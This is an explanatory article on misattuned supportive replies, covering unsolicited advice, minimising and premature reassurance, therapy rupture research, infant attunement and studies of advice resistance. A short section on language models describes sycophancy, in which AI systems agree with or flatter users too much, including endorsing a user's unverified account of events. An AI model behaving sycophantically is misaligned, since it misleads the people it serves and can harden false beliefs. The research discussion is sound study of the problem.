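# Misattuned empathy: unsolicited advice, minimising and premature reassurance in supportive replies, and how they are identified

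## What counts as a misattuned reply

A reply is misattuned when it is offered as support but does not fit what the other person feels and wants at that moment. The person who describes the trouble is the support seeker, and whoever replies, whether a friend, a stranger on a forum or a chatbot, is the supporter. Psychotherapists and communication researchers have written about such replies for decades. People who test AI systems have done so more recently, because many support seekers now turn to chatbots. Three very common forms are unsolicited advice, minimising and premature reassurance.

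An invented example will serve for all three. A woman has just lost her job, and she writes to a friend:

> They let me go this morning. I'd worked there for nine years, and the meeting took ten minutes. I'm still in the car outside the house. I haven't told anyone yet.

If the friend answers, "Get your CV out tonight and message everyone you've ever worked with. The first week matters most," that is unsolicited advice, meaning guidance that the support seeker has not asked for, directly or by implication. It would still be advice if phrased more softly. The coding guide in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), a study of the moves that make up comforting messages, counts "I wonder if you've considered..." as advice.

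Minimising means presenting a feeling or its cause as smaller, more ordinary or less justified than the support seeker finds it, as when the friend writes, "Companies do this every day. It's only a job." Premature reassurance means telling someone that things are or will be fine before finding out what worries them. A friend in a hurry to cheer her up might write, "You'll be fine! With your experience you'll have something better by next month." Nobody can know that, and the friend has not yet found out what worries her, which might be money, shame or the conversation waiting inside the house.

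An attuned reply does not have to be much longer: "Nine years, and then ten minutes. No wonder you're still in the car. Do you want to talk about this morning, or about how to tell them?" The friend responds to the details she chose to mention, treats her reaction as understandable and lets her choose what to talk about next.

Real replies often mix these forms. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025), a study of upbeat replies that clash with the support seeker's mood, includes this reply to someone overwhelmed by homework: "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on." The suggestion to take a deep breath is advice, and the rest minimises the problem.

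### Reply, person and moment

None of the three failed replies is a bad sentence in itself. Three weeks later, the woman might have an interview on Thursday and ask a friend how to explain why she left. She would then want advice, and a friend who said only that interviews must feel frightening after nine years would not be giving her any. "You'll be fine" might work well on Thursday morning, from someone who has already heard what she is afraid of.

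Whether a reply is misattuned depends on the reply itself, the person receiving it and the moment. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) notes that a phrase that sounds validating in one context can sound patronising in another, which is why simple rules for comforting people tend to fail. The person matters as much as the context. People with low self-esteem, for instance, are less receptive than others to replies that reframe their experience positively, but just as receptive to replies that validate their negative feelings.

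Macaulay, Toukmanian and Gordon (2007) tried to measure attunement directly in *Attunement as the Core of Therapist-Expressed Empathy*, using transcripts of short-term therapy with 20 depressed clients. Raters scored each of the therapists' remarks from 1 to 7 for how far it touched what seemed to matter to the client in the moment. They also scored how tentative the remarks were and how far they drew the client into exploring personal meanings. Other raters judged how empathic the therapists sounded, and the clients gave no ratings. Of the three qualities, only attunement predicted the empathy ratings on its own, with a correlation of 0.69. That is a strong link for a small study, but the attunement and empathy scales draw on much the same theory of empathy, so some of the agreement may come from the definitions.

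In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) examined why people who receive support often feel no better for it, or feel worse. They had 67 cohabiting couples fill in a short questionnaire every night for two weeks, and explained the finding by responsiveness, meaning how far the supporter understands, validates and cares for the other person. On days when only the recipient reported any support, the recipient's sadness was 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale with unresponsive support than on days when neither partner reported sharing a trouble. With responsive support, the difference was 0.02. Mood could explain part of this result, since a sad person may judge a partner harshly. It is harder to attribute the whole result to mood because a weaker version of the pattern (0.14 for unresponsive support, −0.01 for responsive) appeared on days when only the partner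 reported the support, and on those days the partner rated the responsiveness while the recipient rated the sadness.

The definition remains difficult to apply because it measures a reply against what the person wants, and people are not always sure what they want. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, point out that a patient may believe they need practical tools when they have a greater need for care, or the reverse. The woman in the car could ask for job-hunting tips because tips are easier to ask for than company. A supporter who gives her the tips may have misread her, but is not automatically to blame, because it was a reasonable reading of her message.

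### What it is not

A reply counts as misattuned only if the supporter means it as support. This separates misattunement from cruelty ("I'm surprised you lasted nine years") and from indifference, such as a thumbs-up from someone who has barely read the message. Misattunement also differs from factual error. A friend can listen well to someone who has lost her job and then give her the wrong deadline for claiming unemployment benefit. Giving her the right deadline in the first minute of the conversation could still be misattuned.

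It is hard to judge whether a reply was meant to comfort or help, since a transcript does not show anyone's intentions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, warn that raters who have to judge intentions rather than the contents of a message resort to guessing. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has intentions at all. For replies from both people and programs, a workable approach is to ask whether the words read as comfort or help, and then whether they fit.

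Besides giving unsolicited advice, minimising or reassuring too soon, a supporter can turn the conversation to themselves by saying, for example, "The same thing happened to me in 2019. I was out of work for eight months, and my wife..." One of the six questions on the rating scale that Kumar and colleagues use concerns this shift of focus. Shared experience can also comfort, and *Mapping Peer Support in Antidepressant Discussions on Reddit* counts it as a way of offering validation. The difference is whether the supporter then returns to the person seeking support, for example by following one sentence about 2019 with a question about that person's morning.

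### Kinds of support

Researchers usually sort supportive messages by what they offer. A scheme from the psychologists Cutrona and Suhr, the Social Support Behavior Code, is in wide use; *Exploring How People Affected by Methamphetamine Exchange Social Support Through Online Interactions* describes it as 23 behaviours in five groups. Three of the groups matter most in a text conversation:

- Emotional support conveys care, through sympathy, empathy or encouragement. ("I'm so sorry. What a horrible morning.")
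- Informational support offers advice, facts, a referral or another way of looking at the situation. ("You can usually claim from the first day.")
- Esteem support affirms the person's worth or competence, or relieves guilt. ("You built that team. A ten-minute meeting doesn't undo it.")

The remaining two are network support, such as offering to be there or reminding the person of others who are, and tangible support, such as a loan.

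Emotional and informational support can each be attuned or misattuned. These categories describe what a supporter offers, whereas attunement depends on whether the support seeker has any use for it at that moment. Theorists of "optimal matching" expect support to do the most good when its kind matches the kind of need. Emotional support also does not reliably make people feel better. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* reports that messages offering a new way to see a stressful event reduced distress where emotional support did not. Less distress is not the same as a better fit, but the result is a reason not to treat warm words as attuned by definition.

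Within emotional support, the codebook in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) separates sympathy, an expression of sorrow at someone's situation, from empathy, which requires the supporter to name the feeling, show an understanding of it or gently ask about it. Reassurance such as "Everything will be okay" does not count as empathy. Neither does a bare "I understand how you feel", because it doesn't specify a feeling.

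### Empathy felt and empathy expressed

Empathy has at least three parts, which Rubin and colleagues describe. Affective empathy is sharing another person's emotion while knowing that it is theirs, as when the friend's stomach drops on reading the message. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding the emotion, for example working out that the ten minutes hurt as much as the dismissal. Motivational empathy is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it.

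People who care a great deal can still send misattuned replies. A friend who responds with a plan for your CV may care more than anyone, and has gone straight from concern to action. Kumar and colleagues, who classed about a fifth of the messages in their 2026 experiment as misattuned, argue that such replies "are not failures of empathy", since they often come from a sincere wish to help. Their transcripts cannot show motive for certain, but the view is plausible, and it explains why telling supporters to care more would be poor advice.

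On this account, a misattuned reply fails at the step from felt empathy (what the supporter feels for someone) to expressed empathy (what the words of the reply convey). *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) describes three phases, in which one person resonates inwardly with another, then tries to convey that understanding, and the other person then receives it or doesn't. There is room for "considerable slippage" between the phases, and Barrett-Lennard expected measures taken at different phases to agree only moderately at best.

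Kumar and colleagues found almost no agreement between how empathic people thought they were and how empathic their messages were judged to be. In their experiment, 968 people comforted a partner who described a trouble such as a job loss or a parent's death. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the partner and also scored the participants' messages by written rules. How empathic participants considered themselves in general accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in their scores. The reports they gave straight after a conversation of how far they had empathised with the partner predicted the scores no better. People may feel differently towards a simulated stranger than towards a friend, and self-reports are a rough guide to feeling. Still, a supporter's own sense of having been empathic looks like very weak evidence that the reply was empathic.

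### Language models as supporters

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions come close to what people actually wrote. This makes its text fluent but not necessarily useful, so developers train it further, with much of this training based on human ratings. In the standard version, people choose the better of two replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until the second model scores its replies higher. Features that raters tend to favour, such as a sympathetic opening, a tidy list of steps or a hopeful last line, become more likely in later replies. This method has a weakness in training for attunement, because the rater who compares two answers to the woman's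 message is usually not the woman in the car, and a preference averaged over many raters is weak evidence of what she wants this morning.

A chatbot may express empathy without feeling it. Rubin and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI would probably do well at recognising emotions but neither shares them nor cares, and *Tool or Companion* likewise describes machine empathy as a simulation built from learned patterns of language. According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people rate text written by AI as more empathic than text written by humans, but rate text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. Whether a reply is misattuned depends on how well its words fit the person's situation, not on what, if anything, the model feels.

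### Validation and endorsement

Suppose the woman adds that her manager had been plotting to get rid of her since spring. Replying "After nine years, of course you feel betrayed" validates her feeling by treating it as understandable in the circumstances. Replying "He set you up, and he should be ashamed" is endorsement, because the friend agrees with her explanation of events and her moral judgement of the manager with only her message as evidence. Clinicians have long distinguished validation from endorsement. NHS Scotland advises staff that validation does not necessarily imply approval.

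A single sentence can both praise a person's character and affirm what they did. The scoring instructions in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) give the example "you're strong for standing your ground, and you're doing the right thing". Under those instructions, only the second half counts as affirming what the person did, because the first half praises their character.

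Here an attuned reply can fail to be good support. The woman may want endorsement, and a reply that gives it would fit her wishes but could still do harm by hardening a belief that may be false. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users too much, and they disagree about whether validation counts as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures emotional validation and moral endorsement separately but treats both as signs of sycophancy, because comfort without any critique may encourage dependence. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats validation as harmless unless it is excessive. The second view suits the woman's first message better, because it contains nothing to criticise.

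Measurements also support the distinction between soothing someone and endorsing their view of events. In *What Users Cannot See* (September 2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, and two AI judges scored the answers for nine behaviours. Soothing and endorsement were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a model can comfort people without taking their side. But the majority vote of untrained readers caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. If the people whose ratings train a chatbot are no better at spotting endorsement, their ratings will do little to discourage it.

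## Empathic failure and repair in psychotherapy and infant research

A therapist who misreads a client usually sees that client again the next week, so psychotherapists have a practical reason to study misattuned replies. Several of them, and the infant researchers who influenced them, came to think that misattunement matters less than what the two people do afterwards.

### Rogers and Kohut on being understood

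The American psychologist Carl Rogers set out the best-known account of empathy in therapy in 1957, in *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change*. He proposed that a client would change if six conditions lasted long enough, whatever techniques the therapist used. The two people must be in contact, and the client must be anxious or at odds with themselves. The therapist must be genuine, must accept the client without conditions, and must understand the client's experience as the client sees it and try to convey that understanding. The client must also perceive the acceptance and the understanding, at least to a small degree.

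Rogers defined empathy as sensing the client's private world "as if it were your own" without ever losing the "as if" quality. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the classic definition. A friend who hears about the woman's dismissal and ends up needing comfort herself has lost the "as if". Rogers's sixth condition requires the understanding to reach the client, because otherwise it has no effect. The 1957 paper treats empathy as a matter of degree and offers little on the single remark that goes wrong. Rogers addressed this more closely in a later essay, *Empathic: An Unappreciated Way of Being*, which describes empathy as a way of being with someone that is "rarely seen in full bloom". In that essay, empathy includes self-correction, because the listener frequently asks whether a guess is accurate and lets the answer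 guide the next one.

Heinz Kohut, the Chicago psychoanalyst who founded self psychology, gave failure a much larger role. He thought that to feel whole and worthwhile, people need recognition from others (he called it mirroring), someone steady to look up to, and the company of someone like themselves. Zimmermann (2019), in *Intersubjective Self Psychology*, explains that patients seek from the therapist whichever of these they got too little of in childhood. A patient who grew up without much recognition will therefore rely on the therapist for it and notice even a slight lapse, such as a forgotten name or a flat answer to good news.

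Kohut thought lapses in empathy were useful if they were small and the therapist repaired them. In his account, the patient feels let down but not overwhelmed, and the therapist notices, works out what caused the hurt and treats the reaction as understandable. The bond recovers, and in the meantime the patient has had to steady themselves a little without the therapist's help. Kohut argued that over many such episodes the patient takes over functions that the therapist used to perform. He called the tolerable disappointment "optimal frustration" and the gradual taking-over "transmuting internalisation". He thought large failures, or small ones that nobody acknowledged, would repeat the injuries of childhood. He saw no need for therapists to fail on purpose, since they would fail often enough anyway.

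Other self psychologists doubted that the frustration was what helped patients. Howard Bacal proposed in the 1980s that patients benefit from a therapist's "optimal responsiveness", meaning whatever response helps that patient at that point. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a case history because every repaired failure involves both a disappointment and an unusually careful response to it, and either could explain a later improvement.

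### Mismatch between infants and caregivers

Infant researchers could film interactions between parents and babies and count what they saw. In *The Interpersonal World of the Infant*, the psychiatrist Daniel Stern (1985) described affect attunement, in which a parent matches the feeling behind a baby's action rather than the action itself. For example, a baby bangs a toy in a steady rhythm, and his mother says "kaaa-bam", with the "bam" landing on each stroke. Her voice follows the build-up and release of the banging, which shows that she has registered how it feels, whereas copying it would only show that she had seen it.

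Stern also instructed mothers to misattune to their babies. One nine-month-old was flailing happily with a toy while his mother, behind him, jiggled his bottom to match the speed and strength of his excitement. He kept playing without reacting. When she deliberately jiggled more slowly than his excitement warranted, he stopped and looked round. Recipients may barely notice good attunement, which would make it hard to measure by asking them.

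Some parents deliberately mismatch their baby's energy without being instructed to. Stern described mothers who respond with slightly less energy than the baby shows, to calm him, or slightly more, to rouse him. To do this, a mother must first read the baby's state correctly. But one mother regularly showed slightly less excitement than her ten-month-old son because she feared that joining in fully would make him lose his initiative. Stern suspected that her habit would dampen the liveliness she wanted to protect.

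Attunement in Stern's sense is narrower than a fit with what someone feels and wants. A friend who answers a run of frantic messages slowly and calmly is misattuned in Stern's sense because the intensity doesn't match, but the reply still fits if the other person wants calm.

The still-face experiment, which the psychologist Edward Tronick published with Als and other colleagues in 1978, tested how babies react when a parent stops responding altogether. Each mother played normally with her baby, who was a few months old, then faced the baby for a few minutes with a blank expression. The babies typically smiled or gestured to win her back, grew sober, tried again and eventually turned away. Later versions add a reunion, in which the mother resumes normal play and researchers watch how quickly the baby recovers.

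The still face, in which a mother stops responding to her baby, is too severe a model of a misattuned reply because it is closer to no reply at all. Tronick's observations of ordinary play are closer to conversation. In 1989, he and Jeffrey Cohn scored mothers and babies from moment to moment and found that the pairs were in matching states only about 30% of the time. Most of the rest was mismatch, which the pairs kept correcting within seconds. Tronick also reported, from work with Andrew Gianino, that babies who had experienced more of these repairs in normal play tried harder to re-engage their mothers during the still face. He took this to mean that repair teaches a baby that mismatches can be mended. However, the researchers did not assign babies to different amounts of repair, so the more persistent babies may have been producing the repairs themselves.

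The 30% figure also depends on how matching is scored. Two people can be in different states and still fit together well, as when one talks and the other listens. The figure makes continuous matching a poor standard for good care, but it does not mean that good parents misread their babies 70% of the time.

### Ruptures: withdrawal and confrontation

From the 1990s, the psychologists Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran studied the equivalent events between adults. They built on Edward Bordin's definition of the therapeutic alliance as agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy, and an emotional bond. A rupture is a disagreement about the goals or tasks, or a deterioration in the bond. In *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, Muran (2019) admits that the word is "memorable and misleading", since many ruptures are slight, and lists "misattunements" among the terms others have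 used for much the same thing.

Ruptures take two main forms, which can occur together. In withdrawal, the client moves away from the therapist or from their own experience. In confrontation, the client moves against the therapist. Suppose a therapist has asked a client to write down her worries every evening. She might withdraw by saying:

> Sure, if you think that's best. Anyway, my sister came to stay at the weekend.

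Two of the signs that trained observers look for are here, deference and a change of subject. Others include very short answers, abstract talk, hopeless self-criticism, and a tone that doesn't match the content, as when someone laughs while describing something painful. The same client might instead confront:

> How is a list supposed to help? I've told you three times I can't sleep, and you give me homework.

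Muran interprets the difference through two needs that people constantly balance: agency (acting on one's own wishes) and communion (staying close to others). Clients who withdraw give up some agency to avoid conflict, while clients who confront the therapist risk losing closeness to be heard.

Withdrawal is much easier to miss than confrontation. In eight studies Muran collected, clients reported ruptures in 25% to 68% of cases. In two other studies, observers who coded the sessions found withdrawal in every session and confrontation in 43% to 91%. Part of the gap between client and observer figures must come from definitions, because a code that applies to every session includes a great deal of ordinary hesitation. Clients may also under-report. Muran found in an early study that patients with a friendly, submissive manner reported better alliances at the start of therapy, and so asks whether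 alliance questionnaires sometimes measure compliance.

### The steps of a repair

Some ruptures need only a quick fix, such as explaining why the evening list might help, clearing up a misunderstanding, dropping the task or acknowledging that the session is making the client anxious. For others, Safran and Muran recommend talking about the rupture itself, which they call metacommunication. In their model, the therapist and client first recognise that something has gone wrong and then explore how each of them sees it, so that the client can express the underlying need.

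Muran illustrates this with a vignette based on a real session. A young woman arrives excited about a Super Bowl half-time show in which the singer M.I.A. raised her middle finger to the cameras. The therapist hasn't heard about it, and she tells him she should have expected this, because he doesn't care about the things that matter to her. He tries to understand, but she cuts him off. After a silence, he admits that he is hesitant to say anything. She goes quiet, moving from confrontation to withdrawal, and he asks what she is experiencing.

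The patient is afraid of how the therapist will take her anger. He acknowledges that he disappointed her and asks more about the fear, which is that he will reject her for being so forceful. He returns to her original complaint only after this, and she can now say that he sometimes doesn't take her seriously enough. She goes on to describe both wanting and fearing to be "an empowered woman", the conflict that had just played out between them.

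He could have defended himself at the start, since he had done little wrong by not watching a football broadcast. A quick, polite apology for missing it would not have addressed her complaint. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists similar steps as core strategies: inviting the patient to discuss the problem, exploring and validating their experience of it, and accepting at least part of the responsibility. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) collected ratings of possible responses to a rupture. Moves aimed at change, such as pointing out a pattern in the client's behaviour, generally scored lower for use during the rupture than for later sessions.

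The evidence for the sequence itself is limited. Safran and Muran derived it from 16 sessions in eight cases, and Muran regrets the lack of a large follow-up. Other small studies support recognising and exploring the problem, but some found that simply changing the task was useful.

### Empathy, repair and outcome

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a partial answer to whether empathy helps clients. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a moderate correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). This accounts for about 8% of the variation in how clients fared, though results differed considerably between studies. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers or therapists predicted outcome better than measures of how accurately therapists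 understood their clients, which is consistent with Rogers's sixth condition.

The correlation between therapist empathy and client improvement may also arise because clients who are getting better think more highly of their therapists, or because therapists find it easier to be empathic with people who are improving. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these explanations from a real effect of empathy.

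The same research group later tested a specific technique, the empathic reflection, in which a therapist puts the client's meaning or feeling back into words. Pooling all the measures across 43 samples and 2,710 clients, Elliott and colleagues (2023) found virtually no relation between reflections and success (a correlation of about 0.02). This held both for what clients did next in the session and for how they fared after treatment. Reflections that guessed at an unspoken meaning did no better than simple ones. The studies counted reflections without judging their quality, so skilful ones may have helped while clumsy ones did harm. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat "It sounds like you feel..." as evidence of empathy.

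The main source on repair is a 2018 meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran, which covered 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 between repair and good outcome. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* gives the confidence interval as 0.10 to 0.47, so the true relation could be slight or strong. An earlier analysis by Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, found a correlation of 0.24 in only three studies with 148 patients.

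According to a 2019 book chapter, also titled *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, the 11 studies compared patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not. If so, the result supports repairing a rupture once it has happened, but leaves open whether a repaired rupture is better than no rupture, as Kohut's theory would predict. Later writers disagree about this. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* credits the meta-analysis with showing that repaired ruptures also go with better outcomes than therapy without ruptures, whereas Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) calls this only an "intriguing possibility", which is the safer reading.

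Ruptures themselves are associated with worse outcomes. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) included only studies that had asked about or observed ruptures directly, and found a correlation of −0.21 across four studies with 301 clients. They could not test whether repair changed this association, and they note that clients who are doing badly may quarrel with their therapists more.

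Training studies come closer to testing whether repair causes improvement, because researchers can teach some therapists to repair ruptures and see whether their clients do better. Muran and his colleagues found that such training made therapists less critical and controlling, and their clients more expressive and less inclined to appease. Yet the 2018 meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of repair training on patient outcomes. It is reasonable for therapists to learn repair, but nobody has firmly shown that it causes clients to improve.

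### Where the accounts part company

None of these writers expects one person to stay attuned to another all the time, but they differ over why repair should help. For Kohut, the patient gains by managing a bearable disappointment. For Tronick, the baby learns that a mismatch can end. For Safran and Muran, the client discovers that they can object and still keep the relationship. These explanations could all be true at different ages.

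Kohut's term "empathic failure" places the failure with the therapist, whereas Safran and Muran think both people produce a rupture, since their needs are bound to clash. Seligman (2020), in *Affects, Attunements and the Intersubjective Self*, similarly reworks Stern's attunement and Kohut's mirroring to put more weight on the relationship and less on the separate self. This view is fairer to therapists, but it can be taken too far. If a friend answers news of a dismissal with "It's only a job", the person who lost the job did not help produce that reply by being upset.

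### Can a single reply be a failure?

Elliott and colleagues describe a session in which a client they call Paula talks about feeling like a failure. Her therapist guesses at how she criticises herself and gets it wrong. Paula says nothing, then sighs deeply. Nearly nine seconds pass before she says "no" and starts to explain it in her own way. Researchers who study conversation turn by turn count empathy as successful only when the client confirms the therapist's understanding, so they would classify this exchange as a failure because of Paula's response.

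That rule can't be the whole definition, although it has the advantage of relying on the person who knows. A deferential client will confirm almost anything, so the rule would count the reply to the client who answered "Sure, if you think that's best" as a good one. The therapist's guess about Paula was also wrong before she sighed, and her sigh only revealed the error.

A single reply can be misattuned even if the next one makes up for it. But it usually can't do the lasting damage that Kohut and the rupture researchers had in mind, which takes a misattuned reply that nobody notices or a long run of them. The psychologist Marsha Linehan's account of invalidation, for instance, concerns children whose feelings the people around them dismiss again and again. Scoring replies one at a time gives a count of misattuned replies, which is a poor guide to how a relationship is going.

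### From therapy to ordinary conversation

A friend can easily use the first steps of a therapist's repair without knowing the theory. Suppose the woman in the car gets the message about her CV and answers, "Yeah, probably. Thanks." Her friend might notice the short reply and write, "Sorry, I went straight to job-hunting. How are you doing out there?" This is close to what Elliott and colleagues recommend to therapists, which is to treat hesitation or lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have misread the client, and to correct the mistake without becoming defensive.

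The later steps of repair don't transfer well from therapy to friendship. A therapist who hadn't heard of M.I.A. can spend half an hour on how the client felt about that, because the session is for the client. A friend who asked the woman to explore what had just happened between them would give her one more thing to deal with that morning. Even for therapy, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* that some patients should have treatment with no work on ruptures, though they have yet to test the scheme.

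Kohut's argument that failures are useful is the least applicable to supportive replies online, because it depends on a long relationship in which someone reliably notices the hurt. A stranger on a forum who replies "cheer up" and never returns does not provide what Kohut called optimal frustration. The support seeker may not return either, which leaves no chance to repair the failure. A chatbot conversation usually allows a second turn, but the support seeker has to be willing to use it, and only tests over several turns can show whether the next reply improves.

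Text also removes most of the warning signs of an empathic failure. Paula's therapist missed a silence and a sigh. In a chat window, a nine-second pause means nothing, and someone may write "Thanks, that helps" because they feel better or because they have given up explaining.

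## Unsolicited advice: why help with the problem can fail the person

People who receive advice they didn't ask for usually explain why the suggestion won't work rather than object to being advised, so the supporter offers another one. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, have an explanation for these exchanges that applies even when the advice is good.

### A trouble treated as a problem to solve

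Jefferson and Lee (1981) explained this in *The rejection of advice* by comparing two activities that can start with the same sentence. In a troubles-telling, someone talks about a bad experience, and the listener attends to the person and what it was like. In a service encounter, a client brings a problem to someone who can fix it. "The boiler broke down on Christmas Eve" could open a chat with a friend or a call to a heating engineer.

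If the friend answers like the engineer, the friend becomes an adviser and the support seeker becomes a client, who is expected to take the solution and use it. The conversation is now about boilers and no longer about the spoiled Christmas. Accepting the advice would complete this change and end the support seeker's account of what happened, so the support seeker resists, often by finding fault with the suggestion. Jefferson and Lee concluded that whether people accept or reject advice in conversation depends largely on when it is given.

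Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017) analyse a telephone call of this kind in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*. Katharine tells her friend Jenny that she got a very bad score in the law school admission test. Jenny asks whether she'll take it again. Katharine says no, and adds that she has stopped crying, was hysterical, and had put a great deal into it. Jenny asks why she doesn't try again. Katharine doubts that she could go through it again, and Jenny replies, "Well just study differently this time."

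Jenny has by now passed over several openings for sympathy, and the word "just" makes things worse. In the exchanges that Holmes and colleagues collected, supporters added "just" after someone had already resisted their advice, to make the suggestion sound easy. But if the remedy is easy, the person looks unreasonable for refusing it, and accepting it means admitting that the trouble was slight and that they could have solved it themselves. This usually led to more resistance. Holmes and colleagues found only a small number of these exchanges in 473 recordings, so their study doesn't show how common they are. *The pursuit of advice on US peer telephone helplines* (2012) does count how often supporters persist after a rejection. In 65 calls to four support lines, call-takers gave advice 188 times and pressed on after a rejection in 32 of those cases.

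People also resist advice from professionals. *Dilemmas of advice* (Heritage and Sefi, 1992) examines visits to first-time mothers by British health visitors, the community nurses who call on families with a new baby. The visitors volunteered most of the advice, usually before the mother had shown any wish for it, and the mothers resisted about three-quarters of this volunteered advice. Some resisted openly by saying that they already knew. Others said only "mm" or "yeah", where a mother who welcomed the information might have said "oh, right". The count therefore depends on treating a flat acknowledgement as resistance, although a mother may say "mm" for other reasons, such as tiredness.

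### What advice implies about the person

Jefferson and Lee's explanation doesn't fully cover the mothers, who often weren't describing a problem when they were given advice. Heritage and Sefi thought the mothers heard the advice as a judgement of their competence. When one visitor remarked that a baby was enjoying whatever he was sucking, the father agreed. The mother defended herself as though she had been criticised, answering that the baby had just had his bottle and wasn't hungry.

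Advice can have this effect even within a family. Shaw and Hepburn's *Managing the Moral Implications of Advice in Informal Interaction* examines telephone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters, in which receiving advice implied that the daughter knew less than her mother and might be at fault. People who seek advice also protect themselves. *Complex advice acceptance as a resource for managing asymmetries* (2007) describes ten peer-tutoring sessions in which graduate students accepted suggestions while claiming they had already had much the same thought.

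These people were protecting what the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson called "face", which they divided into a wish for other people's approval (positive face) and a wish to act without interference (negative face). Advice threatens both. Asking someone "Have you thought about updating your CV?" implies that she may not have, and she must now either do it or explain why she won't. The communication researcher Daena Goldsmith applied these ideas to advice and found, with Kristine Fitch, that people may take a suggestion as caring or as butting in.

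*Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends* (MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues, 2016) measured how much face matters when friends give advice. Pairs of friends spent up to 15 minutes in a laboratory discussing a real, unresolved problem that one of them had. Nobody told the other friend to give advice, but 244 of the 359 people with a problem reported getting some, and they rated it straight afterwards. Politeness meant how far the advice conveyed liking for the person and respect for their abilities and their freedom to choose. It strongly predicted how good people thought the advice was (a standardised coefficient of 0.71) and how far it helped them cope (0.51), but not whether they planned to follow it. Those plans were predicted by the advice's content (0.75), meaning whether the suggestion would work, was feasible, had few drawbacks and matched what they already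 had in mind.

On these figures, someone may fully intend to follow advice that hasn't made her feel any better. But the two outcomes are probably less separate than the figures suggest. One of the politeness questions asked whether the advice made people feel good about themselves, which is close to asking whether it helped them cope. Ratings of politeness and content were also strongly correlated (0.73).

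Help that lowers someone's standing may also add to stress at work. *Dysfunctional Social Support* (Semmer, Kälin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2007 survey of 468 Swiss employees. Employees were asked how often people at work had helped them badly in a difficult situation, in any of eight ways. These included suggesting a solution too soon, not really listening and combining help with reproaches. Employees who received more of this help were more irritable, had more physical complaints and were less satisfied with their jobs, after the researchers allowed for neuroticism, other stresses at work and earlier scores on the same measures. But such help was fairly rare and explained only about 1% of the differences between employees. The scale also adds all eight behaviours together, so it can't isolate the effect of suggesting a solution too soon.

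An earlier experiment by Deelstra and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. In it, a co-worker imposed help on temporary office staff, who reacted badly, though less so when they needed the help. Other psychologists have found that people cope better when support is "invisible", meaning so indirect that they hardly notice it as help and have no reason to feel incompetent.

### Why supporters advise anyway

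Supporters readily give advice, especially to the people they care about. In *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, Feng and Magen (2016) had 117 students and 70 other adults name a close friend and a less close one, then write replies to eight complaints from these friends, such as "My job sucks." None of the complaints included a request for advice, but about 70% of the replies contained some. Among the students, the figure was 76.5% for close friends and 64.7% for less close ones, with a similar gap among the other adults. Real conversations might produce less advice, because participants may have skipped the questions they would normally ask first, knowing that an imagined friend couldn't answer. That would not explain the gap between close and less close friends.

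Feng and Magen suggest that giving advice may relieve the supporter, who feels some of a close friend's distress and wants it to stop. Their data couldn't test this. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed a counselling style called motivational interviewing, describe a similar urge, the "righting reflex", to fix whatever seems wrong with someone and set them on a better course. They consider it natural in people who want to help, and train counsellors to hold it back.

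In their account, the reflex backfires because people who are considering a change usually have mixed feelings about it. A man who drinks too much already knows reasons to stop and reasons to carry on. If the counsellor argues for stopping, he is left to argue for drinking, and he becomes more convinced as he hears himself do it. In 1985 the psychologists Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch tested part of this by having therapists alternate between their normal manner and a more instructive, confronting one. Clients became less cooperative whenever the therapists taught and confronted more.

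The theory concerns people who are deciding whether to change, so it doesn't apply to every trouble. Someone who has just lost a job, like the woman in the car, may have no doubts about wanting another. But the theory fits Katharine fairly well. She had ruled out law school only for the time being, and each time Jenny argued for another attempt, Katharine gave a new reason against it.

### Comfort, then questions, then advice

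The communication researcher Bo Feng has proposed the integrated model of advice-giving, in which the supporter starts with emotional support because a distressed person is in a poor state to consider solutions. The supporter then asks about the problem, to find out whether advice is needed and to avoid suggesting something the person has already tried. The supporter gives advice only after these two steps, if at all.

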